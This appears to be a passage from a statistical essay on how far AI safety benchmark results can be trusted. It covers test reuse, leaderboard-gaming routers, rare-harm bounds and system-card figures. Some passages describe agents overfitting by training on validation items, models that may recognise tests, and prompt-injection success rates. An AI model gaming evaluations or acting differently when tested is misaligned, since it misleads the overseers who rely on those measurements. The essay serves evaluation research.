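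## Does reuse of a test set void its bound?

Every bound so far assumes that the model doesn't depend on which items the benchmark contains. The half-width for the newest model therefore assumes that its developers had not already used those 130 prompts to build it. That assumption is often doubtful for public safety benchmarks, because developers can download the prompts, change something in training, check the score, repeat, and release whichever version scored best.

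The bound still holds for the harm rate on the list itself, provided the final model generates new answers to the prompts. Reuse is a problem when estimating the harm rate on a wider population, because the model may do better on the listed prompts than on others like them. To isolate this problem, suppose the 520 prompts are independent draws from that population.

### Choosing among finished models

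Suppose developers finished $k$ models before anyone drew the prompts. Each score misses its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$, and the probability that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of these. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this union bound:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{j\le k}|f_j-\mathbb{E}f_j|\ge t\Big)\le 2k\,e^{-2nt^2},\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

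The half-width for 520 prompts rises from 6.0 points for one model to 10.1 for 1,000 models and 13.0 for a million. The models all answer the same prompts, so their errors are dependent, but the union bound still holds.

It also covers all the scores at once, so a developer can release the best-scoring model and the interval around its score is still valid. But the score itself is too good on average. If all 1,000 models have a harm rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the lowest score will typically be about 7 points below the true rate.

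### Climbing by chance

A developer who builds new models from earlier scores can do much better than this without making anything safer. Suppose that on every prompt exactly one of two models answers harmfully, and that each does so on half of the population. A router is a program that sends each prompt to one of the two. If it chooses by an arbitrary rule, such as a scrambled function of the prompt's letters, its harm rate is 50%.

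The developer tests 1,000 such routers on the 520 prompts and keeps the 500 or so that score below 50%. On any listed prompt, a kept router makes the harmless choice about 51.7% of the time. The developer then builds a final router that follows the majority of the kept ones. The small advantages add up in the vote, so the final router scores about 22% on the listed prompts. On new prompts its choices are still arbitrary, and its harm rate is 50%.

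The resulting error of 28 points far exceeds the 10.1 points that the union bound allows for 1,000 models. That bound doesn't apply because the final router wasn't one of the 1,000, and a different list of prompts would have led to a different majority. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated leaderboard in a similar way, and note that when a leaderboard returns every score, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For models fixed in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

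### Adding noise to the scores

Adaptive data analysis studies questions that depend on earlier answers from the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many independent items are enough to answer $m$ such questions, each to within $\tau$. Here a question is the harm rate of one model. Questions fixed in advance need a number of items of order $\ln(m)/\tau^2$. If the evaluator releases plain averages and the developer adapts to them, the number has to grow in proportion to $m$. Adding random noise to each score before releasing it reduces the requirement to order

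$$\frac{\sqrt m\,(\ln m)^{3/2}}{\tau^{5/2}}.$$

Noise helps because it makes the released scores differentially private, which means that replacing one item hardly changes the probability of any released result. Whatever the developer builds from those results has the same property. Let $S$ be the list of items and $y$ a model the developer might build. By Bayes' rule, learning that the developer built $y$ multiplies the probability of the list by $\mathbb{P}(y\mid S)/\mathbb{P}(y)$. Privacy limits how much one item can change $\mathbb{P}(y\mid S)$, so by McDiarmid's inequality this probability is close to its mean, $\mathbb{P}(y)$, for nearly every list. The factor is then close to 1, and the list is almost as representative for $y$ as if the developer had fixed $y$ in advance. The argument still needs independent items, because it applies McDiarmid's inequality to them.

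*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved these sample sizes and extended the theory to many statistics besides averages. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that can answer exponentially many questions relative to the number of items, but it is too slow to be practical. Hardt and Ullman showed in 2014 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ items.

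These results describe how the required number of items grows, and they are of little direct use for 520 prompts. If the unstated constant in the formula above were 1, scoring 1,000 adaptively chosen models to within 10 points would take about 180,000 items. Giving every model its own fresh prompts would take about 530,000. Limiting the rounds of adaptation reduces the number needed. If developers learn their scores in $r$ batches and adapt only between batches, on the order of $r\ln(m)/\tau^2$ items are enough.

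### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt reduced the penalty for reuse by having the leaderboard report only the best score so far, rather than a score for every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new score with the best one released. If the new score is better by more than a step size $\eta$, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. The developer of the 1,000 routers would learn little from this, because few of the routers would beat the best released score by more than $\eta$.

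The proof works by counting the possible feedback histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can improve by a step of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, and a short list of when it improved and to what value describes all the feedback. If there are $N$ possible histories, the developer can end up with at most $N$ different models (treating the training data and random seeds as fixed), so the union bound for finished models applies with $N$ in place of $k$. With a suitable step size, the worst-case error for $k$ submissions is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

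Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version in which the developer learns only one bit per submission, whether the model set a new record. The first submission always sets a record, so the $j$-th record among $T$ submissions can arise in at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ ways. The table applies these counts to 1,000 submissions on 520 independent prompts at 95% confidence.

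| What the developer learns while building models | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1 points |
| Whether each model set a record, for at most ten records | 23.1 points |
| Rounded record scores from the Ladder | about 45 points |
| Whether each model scored below 50% | 81.9 points |

The Ladder row uses the theorem's explicit bound with the best step size. The bound in the last row applies to the routers' majority vote, whose error was 28 points, so a valid bound can be much wider than the error a particular strategy causes. Feedback from several accounts weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, and a public safety benchmark may have many developers who read each other's results.

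Nobody can impose a Ladder on a benchmark whose prompts and scoring rule are public, because developers can calculate every score themselves. But developers may still respond mostly to convincing improvements over the previous best, in which case they use little more information than the Ladder would have released. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes this behavior as a prominent explanation for why reuse has done so little visible damage.

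### Measured damage on capability tests

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on one test set throughout a competition and on a second only at the end. Dwork and colleagues reported that comparing the two sets of scores frequently revealed significant overfitting to the first test set. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later made the same comparison across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

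Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image datasets, by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models kept nearly the same order. A shift in the population of images, rather than overfitting, explained most of the drop. These results are reassuring for ranking models but less so for estimating a rate. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images give a half-width of 1.4 points, and many models' accuracy fell by far more than that on the new images.

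Mania and colleagues attributed the lack of overfitting to the similarity of the models. If a thousand models make nearly the same mistakes, luck has much less effect on which one scores best than it would among a thousand independent models. Yang and Chen (2026) quantify this effect in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Their reference case is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete head to head and released the best. In their scenarios, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On a safety benchmark of 520 prompts, the best of 27 variants, each with a true harm rate of 20%, would on average score about 3.5 points too low if their errors were independent, and 2.3 points too low if the errors had a correlation of 0.56.

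The correlation depends on what one imagines redrawing. For five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of about 0.9 across all test items pooled together. For the average of the two benchmark scores it was 0.46, because the smaller benchmark accounted for 91% of that average's variance and the versions agreed less on it. When they redrew whole subjects of MMLU instead of single questions, the correlation was 0.92. They also found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to show a difference, even with no hidden selection. Sampling error already makes those comparisons uninformative, so reusing the test set can't make them much worse.

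Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random training settings and compared the setting that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller tasks. In almost half the CIFAR-10 runs it brought no gain, nearly always because both methods chose the same setting. Rankings barely changed. But random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so the experiment tests selection, not the kind of climbing seen in the router example. It also covers one search at a time, whereas choices from a whole field accumulate on a public benchmark.

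Automated agents do learn from earlier scores. In Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and scores on a fixed set of 2,000 items determined which to adopt. Over 30 runs, a rule that always took the best-scoring change adopted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out items. Even so, the reused set overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points, compared with a half-width of 3.0 points for 2,000 independent items.

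Sun and colleagues propose a stricter rule, REUSE. The agent sees only which changes were adopted, and REUSE divides the permitted error probability among all possible histories of adoptions. It made no false adoptions, and the final classifier improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 under the simple rule. A plain Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false adoptions, but the classifier improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE does better partly because it allots more of the error probability to early rounds, when improvements are large. A comparison in the first round gets 50 times as much as under Bonferroni. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the agent's adaptation to earlier results, so its lack of false adoptions suggests that most false adoptions came from choosing the best of eight and from testing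 many times.

### Short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A Claude agent improved models on eight tasks while seeing only their validation scores. A second agent summarized the method in at most 32 tokens. A third tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. The third agent succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, where success allowed a relative loss of up to 5%. Replacing the numerical scores with the one-bit version of the Ladder didn't make the agents' models worse on held-out data.

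The same union bound applies because a short description can't carry much information about particular items, but the guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, counting every possible 32-token summary gives a half-width of about 20 points for 5,000 items and 61 points for 520. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity.

They then gave the agents the validation items themselves and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding label errors. Validation results were now more than 10% better than held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. Reproducing the model from a 128-token summary failed at all 38 and at 6 of the other 64, so the method detects this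 kind of overfitting well.

### Several ways to be best

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one headline score. Safety benchmarks usually report each hazard category separately, and developers may also track how often a model refuses harmless requests. Allouah and Duchi show that having several criteria makes reuse riskier. When users can weight the criteria as they like, a model that isn't the best overall can be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions set a record and reveal something about the hidden items. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\ln k$, the number of items needed grows with $\sqrt k$, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions.

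Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with routers like those above, submitting between 2,048 and 32,768 of them and then a majority vote. Under one form of feedback, they saw the overall score of each submission that set a new record. Under the other, they saw the separate task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores. On HELM Lite alone, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. These were deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

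### Training on the published prompts

The capability results apply best to a developer who uses a safety benchmark only to choose between a few finished models. Reuse then probably adds a few points of error at most, and the union bound limits this error. Duplicates widen the limit, since the 520 prompts may contain far fewer independent ones. With 52 independent families, the half-width for 1,000 fixed models is 31.9 points.

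Safety tests also lack one protection against overfitting, because each item has only two possible rulings, harmful or harmless. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that overfitting through scores is harder when each item has many possible answers.

If a model is trained on the test prompts, counting feedback histories no longer limits the gap between its score and its harm rate on other prompts, because the information doesn't pass through scores. As a check on their experiment, Fregonara and colleagues trained every type of model on its own test items. On one task, where accuracy had been between 54% and 65%, all of them reached 100%. Choosing settings on the same items had gained at most 1.6 points. A developer can similarly train a model to refuse all 520 published prompts. The score of zero would be correct for those prompts, but the harm rate on others could still be 20%. This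 can happen unintentionally, since published prompts and rewritten versions of them can end up in training data unnoticed. Bertran and colleagues note that a model that has memorized test items would bypass their bounds too.

Training on published prompts may also make the model safer in general and lower its harm rate on other prompts. So a low score on a public list could reflect memorized refusals, a real improvement, or something in between. Evidence that reuse preserves rankings doesn't help much, because it comes from developers who mostly followed the same rules, and rankings can change if one company trains on the list and another doesn't. A claim that a model is safe enough to release also depends on the harm rate itself, and even in the image replications, rates held up less well than rankings.

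None of these experiments compared public with held-out safety prompts. The closest is one of Bertran and colleagues' eight tasks, training models to predict human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Validation and held-out results on that task stayed close as long as the agents saw only scores.

### Splitting the pool before publication

To measure the effect of reuse fairly, a benchmark's builder could randomly split the prompts into two halves, publish one and keep the other secret. Evaluators would later run the same models on both halves with the same judge. A model whose developers never used the public half has the same expected harm rate on each, so a lower rate on the public half would be evidence that reuse had made that rate too low. Models finished before publication provide a check, because they should show no gap beyond chance.

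Writing new prompts afterwards would be less convincing than keeping half of the original prompts secret. The image replications followed the original procedures closely and still produced harder test sets, and a new list of harmful requests could easily differ by as much. Another public benchmark is no substitute, because public lists can share prompts. The builder should also keep each family of related prompts in the same half. Otherwise the secret half would contain close variants of published prompts, and training on the public half would improve the scores on both.

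A third set, made by rewording the public prompts, would help explain any gap. If a model refuses the public prompts but answers the reworded ones, it has learned the wording of the public prompts. If it refuses both sets but answers the secret prompts, it has learned which requests are on the public list, or it may recognize them as a test.

The comparison needs more prompts than most lists contain. With 260 independent prompts in each half, the guaranteed half-width for the gap is 11.9 points, and the normal approximation at a harm rate of 20% gives 6.9. Narrowing the approximate half-width to 5 points takes about 490 prompts per half. The secret half also becomes less useful with repeated use. If evaluators publish detailed results on it, developers can adapt to those too, and a company that runs the test on its own servers may record the prompts. Reporting only whether the gap exceeds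 a stated threshold would keep the secret half useful for longer.

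## Can a valid bound certify that a harm is rare?

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts that its developers have never seen. The bound is then valid, but it may still be too loose to support a safety claim. Only the upper limit matters here, so the whole 5% error probability can go to one side. Hoeffding's inequality places the harm rate below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{1040}}\approx5.4\%,$$

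which would allow 54,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. An exact calculation from the same 520 answers gives a limit about a tenth as high.

### The rule of three

A model with harm rate $p$ gives $n$ harmless answers in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The exact upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

For 520 prompts it is 0.57%. Kaur traces the approximation, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

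The probability of seeing no harmful answers on $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, where $p$ is the harm rate. Hoeffding's inequality replaces this with a much larger upper bound, $e^{-2np^2}$. At a harm rate of 1%, the true probability of a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.5%, but Hoeffding's bound is 90%. The gap grows as harms become rarer. Lowering the upper limit on the harm rate to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean answers with the exact formula and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's inequality.

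The exact limit also holds for a fixed list of prompts with different failure probabilities $p_i$. The probability of a clean run is then the product of the terms $1-p_i$, which is never larger than $(1-\bar p)^n$, so 0.57% is an upper limit on the average $\bar p$. The limit for any one prompt is much weaker, since a single harmless answer rules out only failure rates above 95%, and three rule out only those above 63%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. At that rate, three answers to a prompt would all be harmless 84% of the time.

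Engineers have long certified equipment this way. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 runs without failure may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above requires 22 runs, so 14 is enough only with further assumptions.

### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which is 1/4 per result. A yes-or-no result with harm rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which at a rate of 0.1% is about 250 times smaller. Bennett's inequality uses the actual variance $V$. In the form given by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

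$$\mathbb{E}X-\bar X_n\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

When the variance is tiny, the second term dominates, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

For yes-or-no results, the evaluator can replace $V$ with $p(1-p)$ and solve for $p$. If the judge grades severity on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is unknown. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance $V_n$:

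$$\mathbb{E}X-\bar X_n\le\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The table compares one-sided 95% upper limits for independent prompts.

| Method | 0 harmful of 520 | 10 harmful of 520 | 0 harmful of 5,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.7% | 5.2% | 0.17% |
| Bennett, with $V=p(1-p)$ | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.15% |
| Exact binomial | 0.57% | 3.2% | 0.058% |

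The exact limit is best for yes-or-no rulings, and the empirical Bernstein bound is useful mainly for graded ones. The Bernstein bound is sometimes looser than Hoeffding's inequality. At a score of 20% on 520 prompts, it adds 6.4 points, while Hoeffding's adds 5.4.

### Clean results on related prompts

All these limits assume independence. If the 520 prompts form 52 families whose members always give the same result, the evaluator has only 52 independent results, and the exact limit rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. That is about as loose as the limit Hoeffding's inequality gives for 520 independent prompts.

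The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the results within a family are independent given that rate. The average harm rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the intra-cluster correlation is $\rho=1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. A family of $m$ prompts produces no harmful answers with probability

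$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Raising this to the power 52 gives the probability of a clean benchmark, and the upper limit is the average rate at which that probability equals 5%. The last column of the table shows a common shortcut, which divides 520 by the design effect and puts the result into the exact formula.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Beta-binomial upper limit | Limit from the effective sample size |
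|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size isn't. Using the effective sample size in that formula anyway is too pessimistic here, because the design effect reflects how many failures occur together in a family, whereas a result with no failures depends only on whether any occur. But the beta-binomial model also makes an assumption, that harm rates across families follow a beta distribution. With $\rho=0.1$, the limit is 0.63% if each family shares one result with probability 10% and is independent otherwise, and 0.89% if a few families have a harm rate near 11% and the rest never fail.

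A clean run also provides no estimate of $\rho$, because every result is the same. In Kaur's template for such tests, evaluators report either a correlation estimated from the run or an upper bound on it, and after a clean run they can report only an upper bound. They could estimate $\rho$ from other models that fail on some of the same prompts, although those failures may cluster differently. Without such evidence, the safe assumption is $\rho=1$.

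Adding prompts to a benchmark helps far less if all the prompts share one random harm rate, as they do when it depends on a shared hidden factor. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at the same problem, shows that the probability of no successes in $n$ attempts then shrinks only like $n^{-\alpha}$. With an average harm rate of 1% and $\rho=0.1$, $\alpha$ is 0.09, and the probability of observing no harm is 69% for 520 prompts and 56% for 5,200. The limit of 0.57% therefore applies only to the harm rate at the factor's present value.

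### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper limit shows which harm rates a test makes implausible. To decide on a release, a developer may also want to know how strongly the result favours an acceptable model over an unsafe one. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate $p_u$ with an acceptable rate $rp_u$, where $r$ is less than 1. A clean result on $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

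$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n.$$

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift that one result can produce within a testing budget. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. This would lower someone's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 44%.

The comparison of a rate with half that rate, which may seem arbitrary, also follows from a cautious approach in software engineering. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can defend. Suppose the assessor is 50% confident that the harm rate is at most 0.05% and wants to know whether it is at most 0.1%. For independent tests, the most pessimistic prior puts half the probability at 0.05% and half just above 0.1%. After 520 clean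 answers, the assessor can be only 56% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, which matches Kaur's figure.

To multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, a clean test needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-rp_u)]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

prompts. Kaur derives $\tau$ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, $\tau$ is 0.01. With $r=0.5$, the test then needs 915 prompts at an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

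If the budget allows at most $N$ prompts, solving for the harm rate gives a boundary:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Below this rate, even a perfect result can't shift the odds enough. With 100,000 prompts, $r=0.5$ and the modest aim of halving the odds, the rate is about 0.0014%, or one harmful answer in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular hazard falls below it, because harm rates for the most serious categories are largely unmeasured.

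A stricter judge would count more answers as harmful, which could lift a category above the boundary, but the evidence would then concern this broader set of answers. A clean result on the broader set also limits the rate of severe answers. Showing that severe answers are much rarer still would require knowing what share of the flagged answers are severe.

### False certification and power

A model with a given harm rate may still produce no harmful answers in the test, which Kaur calls false certification. The table gives the probability of this for independent prompts.

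| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 59.4% is the probability that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes, not the probability that a model that passed has that rate. The second probability also depends on how common such models are.

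Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. Kaur simulated the power of eight evaluation suites, meaning the probability that a significance test would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6% and HarmBench 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. The simulation drew the two models' results separately, so it leaves out any gain from pairing their answers to the same prompts.

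The power figures mostly reflect sample size, because the number of prompts is the only input that differs between suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates from sparse published estimates. Not all of the suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges these limits and describes the mathematics as elementary. The work is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. That matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the assumed harm rates.

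### The case for clean results

Kaur mainly argues against dismissing safety benchmarks. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.5%, 138 clean answers halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 458 reduce them tenfold. A clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts would reduce the odds by a factor of 13.7, taking even odds to a 6.8% probability that the model is unsafe. This is strong evidence only if the prompts are independent. If they fall into 52 families, and prompts in the same family always give the same result, the factor drops to 1.3, and a model with a harm rate of 1% passes 59% of the time.

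Kaur also argues that for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer when the elevated rate is above 0.133%. This is correct but easy to misread, because above about 0.27% both results favour the acceptable model. An elevated rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers on average, and an acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce two or three, so seeing only one reduces the odds that the model has the elevated rate by a factor of 6.8. Kaur accepts that one reproduced failure is far stronger evidence than a clean result on whether the model can produce a harm.

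A procedure that separates safe from unsafe models well needs very few repetitions. If it elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability $q_1$ and from an acceptable one with probability $q_0$, each independent failure to elicit harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. In the earlier example of a campaign with rates of 90% and 10%, three failures reduce those odds by a factor of 729.

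The evaluator must know both rates, since a high $q_1$ means little if $q_0$ is just as high. Measuring them is expensive. Suppose the procedure succeeds in all ten campaigns against models known to be unsafe and in none of ten against acceptable ones. The 95% lower limit for $q_1$ is then 74%, and the upper limit for $q_0$ is 26%. These limits guarantee a factor of only 2.9 for each failed campaign, or about 23 for three. Kaur adds that $q_1$ will be too high if the reference model doesn't recognise the test but the model under evaluation does.

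### Looking for rare harms more efficiently

Kaur's boundary applies to evaluators who count harmful answers among independent trials. Kaur notes that the boundary would move if someone showed that adaptive methods need fewer trials than counting does for rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient method for estimating how often a given prompt elicits harm. The method builds an unsafe version of the model by steering the model's internal activations, so it requires access to the weights.

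In importance sampling, an evaluator samples answers from an unsafe version of the model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 0.001% of the time and the unsafe version 10% of the time. Then 1,000 samples from the unsafe version yield about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/10,000 in the ideal case. Finding that many by sampling the original would take about ten million answers. In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

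Such estimates lack the guarantee of the exact limit, so researchers need to test them on harms common enough to count. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for this purpose, with adjustable penalties for underestimates, which can miss a real failure, and overestimates, which can waste auditing effort.

### What system cards report

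Before a release, AI companies publish test results in documents called system cards. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from 2023 to 2025 and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures reported how the results depended on one another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model declined all 300 harmful prompts in an election test. If the prompts are independent draws, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%. The card's child-safety table gives a harmless rate of 100.00% without a number of prompts or an interval, although most rates below 100% have an interval. The interval may be missing because the normal approximation gives a width of zero when all results agree. An exact limit would require only the number of prompts, and would be 3.0% for 100 independent prompts and 0.3% for 1,000.

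Anthropic also ran 12 election scenarios ten times each, with simulated users who gradually escalated their requests. Claude Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 88% of conversations, with a reported margin of ±6%. Treating the 120 conversations as independent gives a 95% margin of 5.8 points, so the reported margin probably doesn't account for the grouping of conversations by scenario. That is reasonable for a claim about only these 12 scenarios. For a claim about a wider range of election misuse, conversations from the same scenario form a family, and a correlation of 0.3 within each family would widen the margin to about 11 points.

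Across all policy areas and seven languages, Opus 5 had a harmless rate of 96.34% ± 0.16%. If this margin follows the same convention, it corresponds to about 53,000 independent results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives 94.67% ± 0.73% for the newer model, which corresponds to about 3,600 results. Neither table gives the number of prompts, so readers can't tell why the margins differ or whether prompts in different languages are translations of one another.

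The cards are most informative where they report two units for the same test, such as attempts and scenarios. In tests of prompt injection, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 5 with reasoning enabled and no added safeguards. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The estimated correlation between attempts in the same scenario is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the 2,800 attempts are about as informative as 190 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single vulnerable scenario.

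In a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. The upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts are independent. The upper limit is 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. In the same test without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios. This is an informal positive control because it shows that the attacks can work.

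Outside testers' results are harder to convert into a limit. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful queries, which gives a limit of 3.0% if the queries are independent. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that it could turn into a weapon. If those prompts were independent, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.045%. If the testers adapted their prompts as they went, the whole effort counts as one campaign, and one failed campaign rules out only campaign success rates above 95%.
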